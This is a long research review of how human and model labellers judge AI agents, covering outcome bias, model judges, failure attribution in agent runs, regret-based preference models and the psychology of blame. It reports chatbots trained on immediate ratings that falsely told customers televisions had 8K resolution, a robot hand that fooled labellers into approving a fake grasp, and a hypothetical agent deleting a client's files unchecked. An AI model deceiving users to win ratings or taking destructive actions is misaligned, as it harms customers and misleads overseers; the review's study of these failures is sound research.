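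Liang and colleagues trained two small open models as chatbots and used a larger model to play the customer, predict the outcome and give the ratings. When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' real score fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two sets had 8K resolution when neither did. When the chatbots were trained on ratings given with simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and the real score rose. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

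They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Right after making a decision, users were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on simulated hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and was 3.71 for the simulated-hindsight chatbot. Buyers returned their purchase 64% of the time with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 23% of the time with the simulated-hindsight chatbot.

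Outcomes were useful here because the chatbot could see the table of features, so an unsuitable television was good evidence that it had misled the customer. Participants learned nothing about the doctor's decision from the patient's death in Baron and Hershey's story, since they already knew the risk. Knowing the outcome helps a labeller when it shows what an agent knew or did, but misleads them when it mostly shows whether the agent was lucky.

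The loss of the client's files could fall into either group, depending on whether the agent ignored a warning in the log or relied on a believable note about a second copy. A labeller who learns only that the files are gone can't tell which happened.

An advantage of simulation over waiting for real accidents is that developers can sample many possible outcomes of the same decision. If a decision works out nine times in ten, most of its simulated outcomes will be good, so one unlucky result won't decide its score. Outcome bias could still matter if labellers punish a bad result much more than they reward a good one.

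Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages, which agents often carry out. Their human study also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so if a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, that person wouldn't have found out and their second rating couldn't reflect it.

### Omission bias in language models

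Models now supply many training labels, so it matters whether they share these habits. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans to the same 22 dilemmas. In some, a person had to choose between self-interest and the greater good, and the models were more altruistic than people. In others, breaking a moral rule would produce a better overall result. Here the models showed a stronger omission bias than people and usually recommended doing nothing.

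A second study, with nearly 500 people, found the same bias in models, along with a tendency to answer "no". A model might say "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain, so its advice depended on the wording. GPT-4o was the only model without this second tendency, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases remained strong when the models faced more everyday dilemmas, although the people in that study did not show them.

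Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from this stage. Developers often use preference labels in fine-tuning, so the result fits the view that labellers' habits end up in models. But fine-tuning also includes example answers and instructions to be cautious, and the comparison doesn't show which part is responsible.

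Results of this kind can be fragile. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* concludes that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up under sounder methods, and describes their moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent. In addition, Cheung and colleagues asked models to make decisions and give advice, not to grade an agent's work. A model that prefers inaction when giving advice might also favour agents that do nothing, but their experiments did not test this.

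### Models as judges

Studies have found many other biases in language models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests on 20 models and found signs of each of the 30 biases they looked for in at least some models. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that language models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars more. These studies suggest that models can pick up human biases, but neither tested how models grade an agent's work.

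*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses an existing catalogue of biases in model judges. One of these, "fallacy oversight", means ignoring errors in reasoning and considering only whether the final result is correct. This is close to outcome bias, because the judge rates the decision by its result. Such a judge would give full marks to an agent that deleted a folder without checking it, as long as the deletion turned out to be correct.

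Most of this research used judges that could only read. An agent acting as a judge can also run commands to check what happened, so it should depend less on first impressions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested this by giving some judges a false warning that a run had already failed an expert's check. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows to a new database, and two judges each confirmed that all 200 had arrived. The judge that hadn't received the warning scored the run 0.99, while the one that had gave it 0.70 and failed it.

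The judge in that example had the right facts and still reached the wrong verdict. A mistaken belief that the agent could have asked for help might be just as hard to correct, even if the judge can look up the agent's permissions. None of these studies tested that, or whether model judges, like people, tend to mentally undo unusual events, controllable events and near misses.

### Finding the wrong step in a long run

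People who label the steps of a long run have to imagine many more alternatives than people who choose between two short answers. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, the best-known dataset of this kind. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems, most of them teams of agents. Some runs had only a few steps, and the longest had 130.

The label marks the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. To find it, an annotator has to imagine replacing a mistake with a correct action and assume that the later steps would adjust to be correct too. This assumption can lead to the overconfidence that Kahneman and Tversky suspected, because a real agent might recover from one mistake and then make another.

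The three annotators, all experts on AI agents, first divided up the runs and recorded which agent was at fault, which step was wrong and why, marking any answer they were unsure about. They then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each checked a colleague's work. Each annotator was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they initially disagreed about roughly a fifth of the doubtful cases.

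The written instructions for annotators did not quite match the definition. If several agents made mistakes, annotators had to pick the agent that made the most serious one and then find that agent's wrong step, but the most serious mistake isn't always the earliest decisive one. Annotators also had to choose an agent when none had made an obvious mistake, so every failure was blamed on an agent, including failures that may have been nobody's fault.

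Language models did badly at reproducing the labels. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing, averaged the same way. Accuracy on steps fell close to zero in the longest runs.

Some of the trouble was in the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the cases and found 14 of them uncertain. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, one agent told another to click on a button that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one problem.)

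GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that some of the models' apparent mistakes were reasonable answers to questions with more than one reasonable answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer collection of failures, measured agreement between its expert annotators before any discussion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. Experts agree much more often than chance, but they still disagree enough that individual habits could affect their labels.

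The order of events could also influence these labels. People tend to imagine undoing the first event in a causal chain, which fits the definition of the correct label as the earliest decisive error. But when events are independent, they tend to undo the last one, and an annotator who does this will label too late a step. Nobody has yet compared Who&When's labels with these patterns, and experts who follow written rules may be less prone to them than people reading a short story.

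Developers can also build an order effect into a model judge. One of the Who&When methods shows the judge a run one step at a time and stops at the first apparent mistake, so the judge never considers later steps. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tells its judge to reason about counterfactuals and, when an error spreads through data, to prefer the earliest step responsible. Preferring the earliest step may be sensible, but an agent trained on the results would learn about early mistakes even when a later agent could easily have caught them.

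Running the alternative is better than imagining it. Ma and colleagues changed the instruction or plan at a suspected step and reran the system from there. In their main tests, this turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes. They also found that several changes could each make the same failed run succeed, which is a problem for any label that allows only one wrong step. A failed repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was wrong, though, because the agent may lack the skill to carry out the corrected instruction.

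Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. Who&When Pro, a 2026 dataset, contains 12,326 labelled failures, each made by adding a single error to an otherwise successful run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, welcome such methods because someone who only reads a finished log can't tell what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. However, added errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a judge that finds them may still miss natural errors.

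Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn that re-runs can differ from the original run. They saved a test system at 24 points and restored it from each, with no language model involved. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when the failure rate was 20%. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed the differences. None of the differences changed the final grade, but a researcher who compared the copies only with one another would have thought the re-run was exact.

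### Modelling what labellers believe

Many labels will continue to come from people or models who misunderstand what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting for this by modelling what the labeller believed. In an early experiment they describe, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes only moved in front of it. On video this looked like a grasp, so people approved. A developer who knew that the labellers thought they had seen a grasp could count the approval in favour of grasping instead of what the hand really did.

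Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw:

labeller's rating = sum over features of (how strongly the labeller believes the feature is present × how much they value it)

true value = sum over features of (how strongly the feature is really present × how much they value it)

The two formulas use the same values but different facts. A developer who knows the labeller's beliefs can work out the values from the ratings, then apply them to what really happened.

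This works only if the ratings contain enough information. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a labeller rates four pieces of code. One has a security flaw that the labeller doesn't notice, and the other three have none. The ratings are the same whether the labeller hates security flaws, likes them or doesn't care, so a system trained on them could end up rewarding flaws. The problem disappears if the labeller also rates a fifth piece of code and notices the flaw in it. If the labeller gives the piece with the unnoticed flaw 2 points for being valid, and gives the fifth piece −3 although it is equally valid, the flaw must be worth −5. The developer can then subtract 5 points from the piece with the unnoticed flaw as well.

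Lang and Forré's method deals with mistaken beliefs about what an AI did. Extending it to mistaken beliefs about what the AI could have done would require a feature such as "passed up a chance to ask". A labeller who wrongly thinks the agent could send messages would believe the feature was present when it was absent, and would rate the agent lower. If the developer knew about the mistake, they could learn from the lower rating how much the labeller values asking, without teaching the agent that it had done something wrong. Nobody has tested this extension.

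In practice, it is hard to find out what the labeller believes. Lang and Forré's results are theoretical, and at first assume that the developer knows the labeller's beliefs exactly. They then show that a less exact model can work if it is flexible enough to represent the labeller's real values and beliefs, and if the ratings still leave no ambiguity about those values. They suggest building one by prompting a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the model that might have the same blind spots. They call this "the most speculative part" of their proposal, because a model that can imitate what people say may not represent what they believe. To account for imagined options, the model of the labeller would also have to predict which alternatives a particular labeller thought of, although the label usually records only which run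 they preferred.

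## The view that comparison with a better option makes feedback useful

Although imagined alternatives cause many errors, a labeller who ignores them and judges only what an agent did and how it turned out can't tell a good decision from a lucky one. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a waste of money, and it is still a bad decision when the ticket happens to win. To see that, a person has to compare buying the ticket with keeping the money, and consider all the draws in which the ticket would have lost.

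The agent on the office server would be lucky in the same way if it deleted a folder without checking it and the folder held nothing of value. A labeller who knows that the agent could have freed the same space at no risk by clearing the cache will still mark it down. Comparison can also count in an agent's favour, when all its options were poor and it chose the best one.

A learner needs comparisons because it has to choose between actions. A score of six out of ten is little help to an agent unless there is some sign of whether its other options would have scored four or nine.

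### Learning from "if only"

The psychologists Kai Epstude and Neal Roese made a similar case about people in 2008 with their functional theory of counterfactual thinking. They argued that people imagine better alternatives after a failure mainly because it helps them reach their goals next time. Roese and Epstude (2017) updated the theory in *The functional theory of counterfactual thinking*. The theory describes two routes from thought to behaviour.

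The content-specific route depends on what the person imagined. Someone who misses a flight thinks "if only I had left earlier", decides to leave earlier in future, and catches the next one. In the content-neutral route, the details of the thought don't matter. Imagining a better result makes the person feel bad about the real one, which makes them try harder in general.

Several experiments support the theory. Roese (1994) found that people who imagined how they could have done better at solving anagrams went on to do better at later ones. In *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking*, Hammell and Chan (2016) had 42 students play a simulated archery game three times, with a short task after each of the first two games. One group wrote down ways their score would have been better, another wrote down ways it would be better next time, and a third drew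 pictures. Both groups that thought about their scores improved from each game to the next. The group that drew pictures improved only after the first game, and its overall gain could have been due to chance. A second experiment, in which 42 people balanced on a wobble board, gave similar results.

This evidence is modest because each group had only 14 people. It also doesn't show that imagining an alternative caused the improvement, because students who just thought about archery for the same two and a half minutes might have improved as much.

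In the archery game, students who thought about the past listed an average of 4.21 things within their control and 2.71 outside it, while those who thought about next time listed 5.21 and 0.79. These figures come from *Correction* (Hammell and Chan, 2020), which fixed errors in those first published. If the content-specific route explained the improvement, thinking about next time should have helped more. Hammell and Chan had predicted that it would, but they found no reliable difference between the groups.

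Other experiments suggest that counterfactuals can hinder learning. In *If only I could stop generating counterfactual thoughts* (2012), Petrocelli, Seta and colleagues gave 41 students a practice exam in four subjects, showed them the right answers, and asked for the first thought that came to mind about each question. The students then studied for as long as they liked, with a five-minute minimum, before taking a final exam. They improved only in subjects where they had written no counterfactuals.

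The students might have written counterfactuals about subjects they disliked and would have neglected anyway. To rule this out, Petrocelli and colleagues ran a second experiment with 57 students. After each wrong answer, a randomly chosen half wrote how they might have got it right, while the rest wrote whatever came to mind. The counterfactual group chose to study for an average of 136 seconds beyond the required five minutes, and the other group for 183 seconds. Only the other group improved reliably on the final exam.

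Petrocelli and colleagues think that counterfactuals gave students a false sense of competence. A student who writes "I should have read the answer choices more thoroughly" can believe they knew the material all along and don't need to study it. This may also help reconcile the two sets of results, because the archery players had to play again whatever they thought, while the exam students could decide they had studied enough.

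Roese and Epstude accept that findings of this kind challenge their theory, and they discuss evidence that many counterfactuals take a form people can't easily act on. They still conclude that counterfactual thoughts about one's own life are generally beneficial. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, a review article, concludes more narrowly that imagining a better result helps when a similar situation is likely to recur and the person believes a different result is feasible, but not when the situation can't recur or nothing can change.

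Imagining better alternatives may also make people feel worse. Broomhall, Phillips and colleagues (2017), in *Upward counterfactual thinking and depression*, pooled results from 13,168 people and found that those who imagined better alternatives more often tended to have more symptoms of depression (r = 0.26). This correlation doesn't show whether the thoughts cause the symptoms or the reverse.

None of these studies involved training an AI agent. The archery players and exam students had to learn from alternatives they imagined themselves, whereas in training a labeller imagines the alternative and the agent learns from it. Labellers usually have no failure of their own to explain away, so the problem that Petrocelli and colleagues found seems less likely to arise. An agent's tasks also tend to recur, often thousands of times. But the imagined result was feasible only if the agent could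 really have done what the labeller imagined.

A bigger obstacle is that a preference label, unlike a written correction, can't record which alternative the labeller imagined. Developers who collect corrections might do better to ask what the agent should do next time, because that wording led the students in Hammell and Chan's study to list fewer things they couldn't control. Nobody has tested whether the wording has the same effect on labellers.

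### Why naming the unusual cause often helps

Someone who writes a correction must choose which alternative to mention. As norm theory predicts, people tend to choose one that would undo something unusual. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that this choice is often sensible. They imagine a student who has failed a test. She would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher, and also if she had drunk less the night before, but only the thought about drinking is useful to her. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that when people call something "the cause", they are usually picking out a good thing to change.

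Their main example comes from an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk for the administrative assistants. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they often take hers. One morning, a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later, she needs to write down an important message and has no pen. She would have had one if either had not taken one, but people mostly agreed that the professor caused the problem (5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) and disagreed that the assistant did (2.8).

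Both groups often took pens, so the professor's action was abnormal mainly because it broke a rule. Hitchcock and Knobe use "norm" to mean both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen, and they suggest that people combine the two into one sense of how normal an event is.

Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people named the professor only because they wanted to blame him. They asked 3,422 people about cases in which nobody deserved blame for the outcome. In one, a doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist gives the other required approval, and the patient recovers. People rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery (3.9) than the pharmacist's (2.5). In another, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch a battery at the same time, although only the black one is supposed to touch it. The red wire scored 4.9 and the black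 wire 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern. The wire result suggests that people apply norms to machines when they know how a machine is supposed to work.

Hitchcock and Knobe give several reasons why it is better to change the abnormal factor. One is that the change is more likely to work again. If a journal reviewer rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times a page, the author should try to get a different reviewer, because removing every "and" would please hardly anyone else. A second reason applies when the abnormal factor is wrong in itself. Stopping the professor from taking pens solves the problem without punishing the assistants, who did nothing wrong.

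Their last reason concerns systems in which each part has its own job. If Lauren is supposed to oil the machines in a factory and forgets, the manager could tell Jane to do it instead. But Jane would then have less time for her own work, and they would both have to keep checking who has done what, so it is simpler to get Lauren to do her job.

### A worked case

In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) turned this idea into a formula. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining the situation several times, sometimes with the cause and sometimes without it. The more normal the cause is, the more often people imagine it happening.

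When people imagine the situation without the event, they check whether the outcome disappears. When they imagine it with the event, they let other things vary and check whether the outcome still occurs. If an outcome needs two events, A and B, the formula becomes:

strength of A as a cause = (1 − normality of A) + (normality of A × normality of B)

Suppose the agent on the office server lost the client's files because it deleted a folder with a misleading name without checking inside. Either a clear name or a quick check would have prevented the loss. Suppose also that the agent rarely deletes anything unchecked, so doing so has a normality of 0.1, and that misleading names are common in the office, so they have a normality of 0.9.

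In 90% of the versions a person imagines, the agent doesn't delete the folder unchecked, and the files always survive. In the other 10%, it deletes the folder unchecked, and the files disappear if the name is misleading, which it is 90% of the time. The strength of the deletion is therefore 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99. The strength of the misleading name is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19.

| | Normality of deleting unchecked | Normality of misleading names | Strength of the deletion | Strength of the name |
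|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, untidy office | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Careless agent, tidy office | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

In the untidy office, most people would blame the loss on the deletion, which would lead them to give the agent good advice, to always look inside a folder before deleting it. That habit would protect against all the other misleading names too, whereas renaming one folder would prevent only one accident.

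The bottom row of the table shows how the advice can fail. This agent routinely deletes folders without checking them, usually without harm because the names are clear. When it eventually destroys something, the misleading name stands out. People would say that someone should have named the folder properly, and the agent would keep its habit until another misleading name caused the same problem. The advice is even worse when an agent with bad habits does something good for once. If the careless agent stops to ask the employee and the disk fills up while it waits, asking is the unusual event. A labeller who criticised it for asking would push it back towards deleting folders unchecked.

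Knowing the rules can prevent this mistake. Icard and colleagues describe an experiment with another version of the pen story, in which the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, and the professors weren't allowed to but always did. People judged mainly by the rule and still tended to name the professor as the cause. So a labeller who knows that agents must check folders before deleting them may still name the deletion, however common it is. But agents are new, and many offices have no such rule, so a labeller may have only the agent's usual behaviour to go on. Hitchcock and Knobe acknowledge that the way people choose causes won't always lead to the best change, and defend it only as a good general guide.

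The formula also predicts a reversal like the one Henne and colleagues found when they compared actions with failures to act. If either of two events would have been enough on its own, each one's causal strength equals its normality, so an abnormal event should seem like less of a cause. Icard and colleagues tested this with stories about two people, Billy and Suzy, including one in which breaking company policy led to information being deleted from a network. When the outcome needed both people's actions, the 426 participants in the analysis agreed more strongly that Billy had caused it if he had broken a rule (5.61 out of 7) than if he hadn't (3.37). When either person's action was enough, breaking a rule lowered Billy's rating from 4.18 to 3.25.

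A second experiment found the same reversal with events that were merely unlikely, such as a high roll of the dice. A wish to blame rule-breakers would have raised Billy's rating in both kinds of story. A later study of 1,008 people, by a team that included Knobe and Icard, supported two more of the formula's predictions. One was that breaking a norm raises a person's rating more when the other person has also broken one.

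### Two models of a preference label

Knox and colleagues applied the idea of comparison with a better option to preference labels. Developers usually assume that every step an agent takes earns some reward, which may be negative, and that labellers have a rough sense of how much. The rewards developers infer from the labels depend on what they think makes a labeller prefer one segment of the agent's behaviour to another.

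The usual assumption is that labellers tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected within it:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(return of segment 1 − return of segment 2)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. If the returns are equal, the labeller is equally likely to choose either segment. If segment 1's return is 2 points higher, the labeller chooses it about 88% of the time.

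Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two segments that show a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the segment ends just before it hits. In the other, the car heads for a crash but swerves and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape scores −1 and a crash scores −100. The speeding car has a return of 0, because it hasn't hit anything yet, and the car that escapes has a return of −1. The formula therefore gives a probability of about 73% that a labeller will prefer the speeding car. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the escape.

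Their alternative uses two quantities. The value of a situation, V*, is the total reward an agent can expect from that point on if it always acts as well as possible. The value of an action, Q*, is the total it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The difference, Q* − V*, is called the advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The formal regret of a segment is the sum of these shortfalls:

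regret = sum over the steps of [V*(state) − Q*(state, action)]

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1)

The car that escapes has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best result it could still get. If the speeding car started out safe and can no longer stop, its regret is 100. The regret model therefore predicts that labellers will almost always choose the car that escapes.

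The regret model also correctly counts buying the lottery ticket as a mistake, even if the ticket wins. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays out $1 on average. Buying it is worth −$1 and keeping the money is worth $0, so the regret is $1 either way. If the ticket wins $100, the return is $98, and a labeller who went by partial return would recommend buying another ticket.

The two models predict the same label when both runs start from the same point, continue until the task is over, and don't depend on chance. The choice between the models therefore matters most when labellers see only part of a run, the runs start in different places, or chance affects the result.

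### What the labels can reveal

Knox and colleagues asked which kind of label a learner would learn more from. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels covering every possible pair of segments would be enough to work out the best behaviour.

Partial return can fail even in a simple choice between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action earns nothing. The risky action wins 11 points half the time and loses 10 points half the time, for an average gain of half a point, so the agent should take the risky action. If the prize were 9 points, the risky action would lose half a point on average, and the agent should take the safe one.

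Suppose a labeller always prefers the higher partial return and never makes a mistake. With either prize, they prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. The labels are the same for both prizes although the best action is different, so no learner could use them to tell which action to take.

A labeller who goes by regret gives different labels, and these show which action is best whether the prize is 11 or 9. When the prize is 11, the risky action has no regret and the safe one has a regret of 0.5, so the labeller prefers the risky action even when it loses. When the prize is 9, the labeller prefers the safe action even to a risky one that wins.

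A labeller who goes by partial return is more informative if they sometimes make mistakes, because they make fewer when the prize is larger. Under the usual formula, they would choose the safe action over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 labels, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100. With enough labels, a learner could work out the size of the prize from the error rate, but no developer is likely to collect that many labels on a single choice.

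Knox and colleagues proved that regret labels identify the best behaviour in general. Regret is never negative, and a segment has zero regret only if every action in it was the best available. The segments that no other segment beats are therefore exactly those made up of best actions. Any set of rewards that fits all the labels must rank the same segments highest, so the same behaviour must be best under those rewards.

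Partial return has another weakness, which remains even if labellers make mistakes. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, so it should hurry. If it gained 1 point per step instead, it should stay away from the goal for as long as possible. But changing −1 to +1 adds 2 points to every step, so the difference in partial return between two segments of equal length stays the same. The labels would therefore be the same in both cases, and a learner couldn't tell whether to hurry or stay away. Developers often avoid this problem by making every run the same length. Regret labels don't have it, because changing which action is best also changes which segments have the least regret.

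A similar problem can affect language models, because developers who fine-tune them usually treat a whole answer as a single step. Labels based on partial return then reflect only the immediate reward and contain no information about how much later rewards should count.

### What the labeller has to know

These proofs are about which labels would be most useful, not what people do, although Knox and colleagues also found that regret predicted their participants' choices better than partial return did. The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when labellers know little about the task.

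The model also assumes that labellers care more about good decisions than good results. Baron and Hershey's participants did not fully separate the two, since they thought less of a doctor's decision when the patient died. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or the design of the labelling screen can influence which they choose.

The option the labeller considers best must also be one the agent really had. Suppose the best thing the agent on the office server can do is report that it couldn't free the space, which is worth 6 points. If it does so, its true regret is 0. But a labeller who thinks it could have sent the employee a message, and gives that 10 points, sees a regret of 4. If the other segment shows an agent on a different server making a small mistake with a regret of 2, the labeller will probably prefer the segment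 with the mistake.

If both segments began with the same decision on the same server, the imaginary message would add 4 to both regrets, and the labeller would still prefer the better segment. Mistakes about an agent's options should therefore do less harm when labellers compare two attempts at the same task from the same starting point. This follows from the formula, but Knox and colleagues did not test it.

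People may also compare an agent's action with its usual behaviour rather than its best option. James MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy, meaning how it tends to behave at the time. An action that earns praise when the agent usually does worse can earn criticism once it usually does better. The researchers' training method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour.

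Suppose an action is worth 6 points, the agent usually manages 4, and the best option is worth 10. The action deserves praise when compared with the agent's usual behaviour, because it is 2 points better, but it has a regret of 4 when compared with the best option. If the agent improves until it usually manages 6, the same action will no longer deserve praise by the first comparison, although it is still worth 6. A developer who treats praise from early in training as a permanent score can therefore misjudge the action, because the praise may only mean that the agent used to be worse.

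## The view that blame for machines rests on other judgements

An imagined alternative can distort or improve a judgement only if it comes before the judgement. Some psychologists think people often judge first. In their account, people who hear about the lost client files quickly blame the agent, the employee or the firm, then justify this by saying "it should have asked first". Other psychologists think alternatives do influence blame, but only alongside what the agent knew, what it intended and what its job was. In either case, correcting a labeller's mistakes about an agent's options might change the verdict less than norm theory suggests.

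*Causal conceptions in social explanation and moral evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) describes a change in how psychologists view people who explain events. Theories of counterfactual thinking treated these people as "reconstructors" who work out how things might have gone, while newer research treats them as "moralists" whose views of right and wrong affect what they see as the cause.

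### Deciding whom to blame first

The best-known evidence for the newer view comes from *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992). In the experiment, 174 students read a story about John, who drives home at 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone and hits another car at a junction, injuring its driver. Half the students read that John was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and the other half read that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included a second cause of the crash, either oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or the other driver ignoring a stop sign.

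Of the 87 students who read that John was hiding a present, 43 (49%) named him as the primary cause of the accident, compared with 69 of the 87 (79%) who read that he was hiding cocaine. On a scale from 0 to 10, students also rated him as more of a cause when he was hiding cocaine (6.50) than when he was hiding the present (5.70). John drove at the same speed in both stories, so what he was hiding shouldn't affect whether driving more slowly would have prevented the crash.

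Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, built a general theory around such results. In his culpable control model, people assess three kinds of control, each a matter of degree. Alicke wrote about people, so the table's questions about the office server extend his model to AI agents.

| Kind of control | What people assess | Question about the office server |
|---|---|---|
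| Volitional behaviour control | Whether someone acted freely and on purpose | Did the agent choose to delete the folder, or did someone order it to? |
| Causal control | How much the action affected the outcome | Would the files have survived without the deletion? |
| Volitional outcome control | Whether someone wanted and foresaw the outcome | Did the agent know that the folder held the only copy? |

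Most theories of blame include something like these questions. Alicke added that people also react emotionally to the harm and to whoever was involved, and that a negative reaction biases their answers. He called this "blame validation". People may accept weaker evidence, exaggerate how much control someone had, or look for facts that support the blame they already want to assign.

In an unpublished experiment that Alicke describes, people read about a subway passenger who felt threatened by four teenagers and shot one of them dead. They then chose three of four witness statements to read, from two for the prosecution and two for the defence. Of those told that the teenagers were star athletes collecting money for their team, 75% chose more prosecution than defence statements, compared with 40% of those told that the teenagers were gang members.

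In norm theory, alternatives come to mind first and make people feel worse, but in Alicke's model the bad feeling can come first and influence how people see the alternatives. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) makes the stronger claim that blame is an automatic judgement that people support by revising the evidence.

### Do alternatives follow blame?

In his second experiment in 1992, Alicke looked directly at which alternatives people imagine. He told 290 students about Robert, who had four mishaps on the way to a concert and missed it. Each mishap delayed him equally, but only one was his fault. The students listed three ways events could have gone differently so that Robert arrived on time.

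In their imagined alternatives, students mostly changed whatever was Robert's fault. In the version where police stopped him for driving 60 mph in a 25 mph zone, they undid the speeding 57 times, his longer route 15 times, his flat tyre 11 times and a minor collision 9 times. In each version where the police stopped him by mistake, they undid the stop at most 34 times.

This fits the idea that alternatives follow blame but doesn't establish it, because the blameworthy events were also easier for Robert to control. He could have slowed down, but he couldn't have prevented a police officer from mistaking his car for a stolen one. People tend to imagine controllable events going differently anyway, so they may have imagined Robert driving more slowly and blamed him as a result.

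The story about John avoids this problem because his driving was the same in both versions. But hiding cocaine breaks a norm, unlike hiding a present, so Hitchcock and Knobe's theory that people treat wrong actions as abnormal could also explain why John's trip stood out more as a cause when he was hiding cocaine.

Another of Alicke's experiments is harder to explain in this way. Participants read about a psychiatrist deciding whether to release a patient from hospital, and learned how the decision turned out before they assessed the facts behind it. When it had turned out badly, they thought the same facts better supported the option the psychiatrist had rejected. Someone who learns that the client's files are gone could likewise decide that the log had supported asking the employee all along, although nobody has run this experiment with an agent's log.

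Alicke accepts that people consider alternatives. He discusses a 1989 study by Gary Wells and Igor Gavanski in which an employer orders an employee a dish containing wine, and she dies of an allergic reaction. Participants saw his choice as more of a cause of her death if the other dish he had considered contained no wine. Alicke attributes this to the employer having more control when a safe dish was available. He disputes only the extra assumption that surprising or harmful outcomes give people a special motive to imagine them undone.

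Alicke's figures also suggest that motives adjust causal judgements without replacing them. In the fourth experiment of 1992, 382 students read about Jack Starn, who poisoned his business partner either deliberately or by accident. Alicke measured how far students rated the poisoning above the other possible causes of the death. The average was 4.98 when the death depended on the poison and −0.95 when it didn't. Intention made a much smaller difference: the average was 2.75 for deliberate poisoning and 1.94 for accidental poisoning.

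### Malle's path model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, give alternatives a definite but limited place. In their path model, a person notices that something has violated a norm and asks whether an agent caused it. If so, the person asks whether the agent did it intentionally. The next questions depend on the answer:

- If the act was intentional, the person considers whether the agent had a good reason.
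- If it was unintentional, the person considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and whether it could have done so.

The agent on the office server deleted the folder on purpose but did not mean to lose the client's files. If people judge it as they judge a person, they will ask whether checking the folder was part of its job, and then whether it could have checked or asked the employee. Imagining that the agent had messaged the employee bears on the second question. If the agent had destroyed the files to punish the client, people would consider its reason instead, and imagining other ways to free the space would add little to the blame.

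Malle and colleagues cite evidence that imagined alternatives affect judgements of what someone could have prevented. In a 1997 study, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to the precaution of putting on seat belts. People in higher positions also tend to receive more blame for bad outcomes, because others think they have a greater duty to prevent such outcomes.

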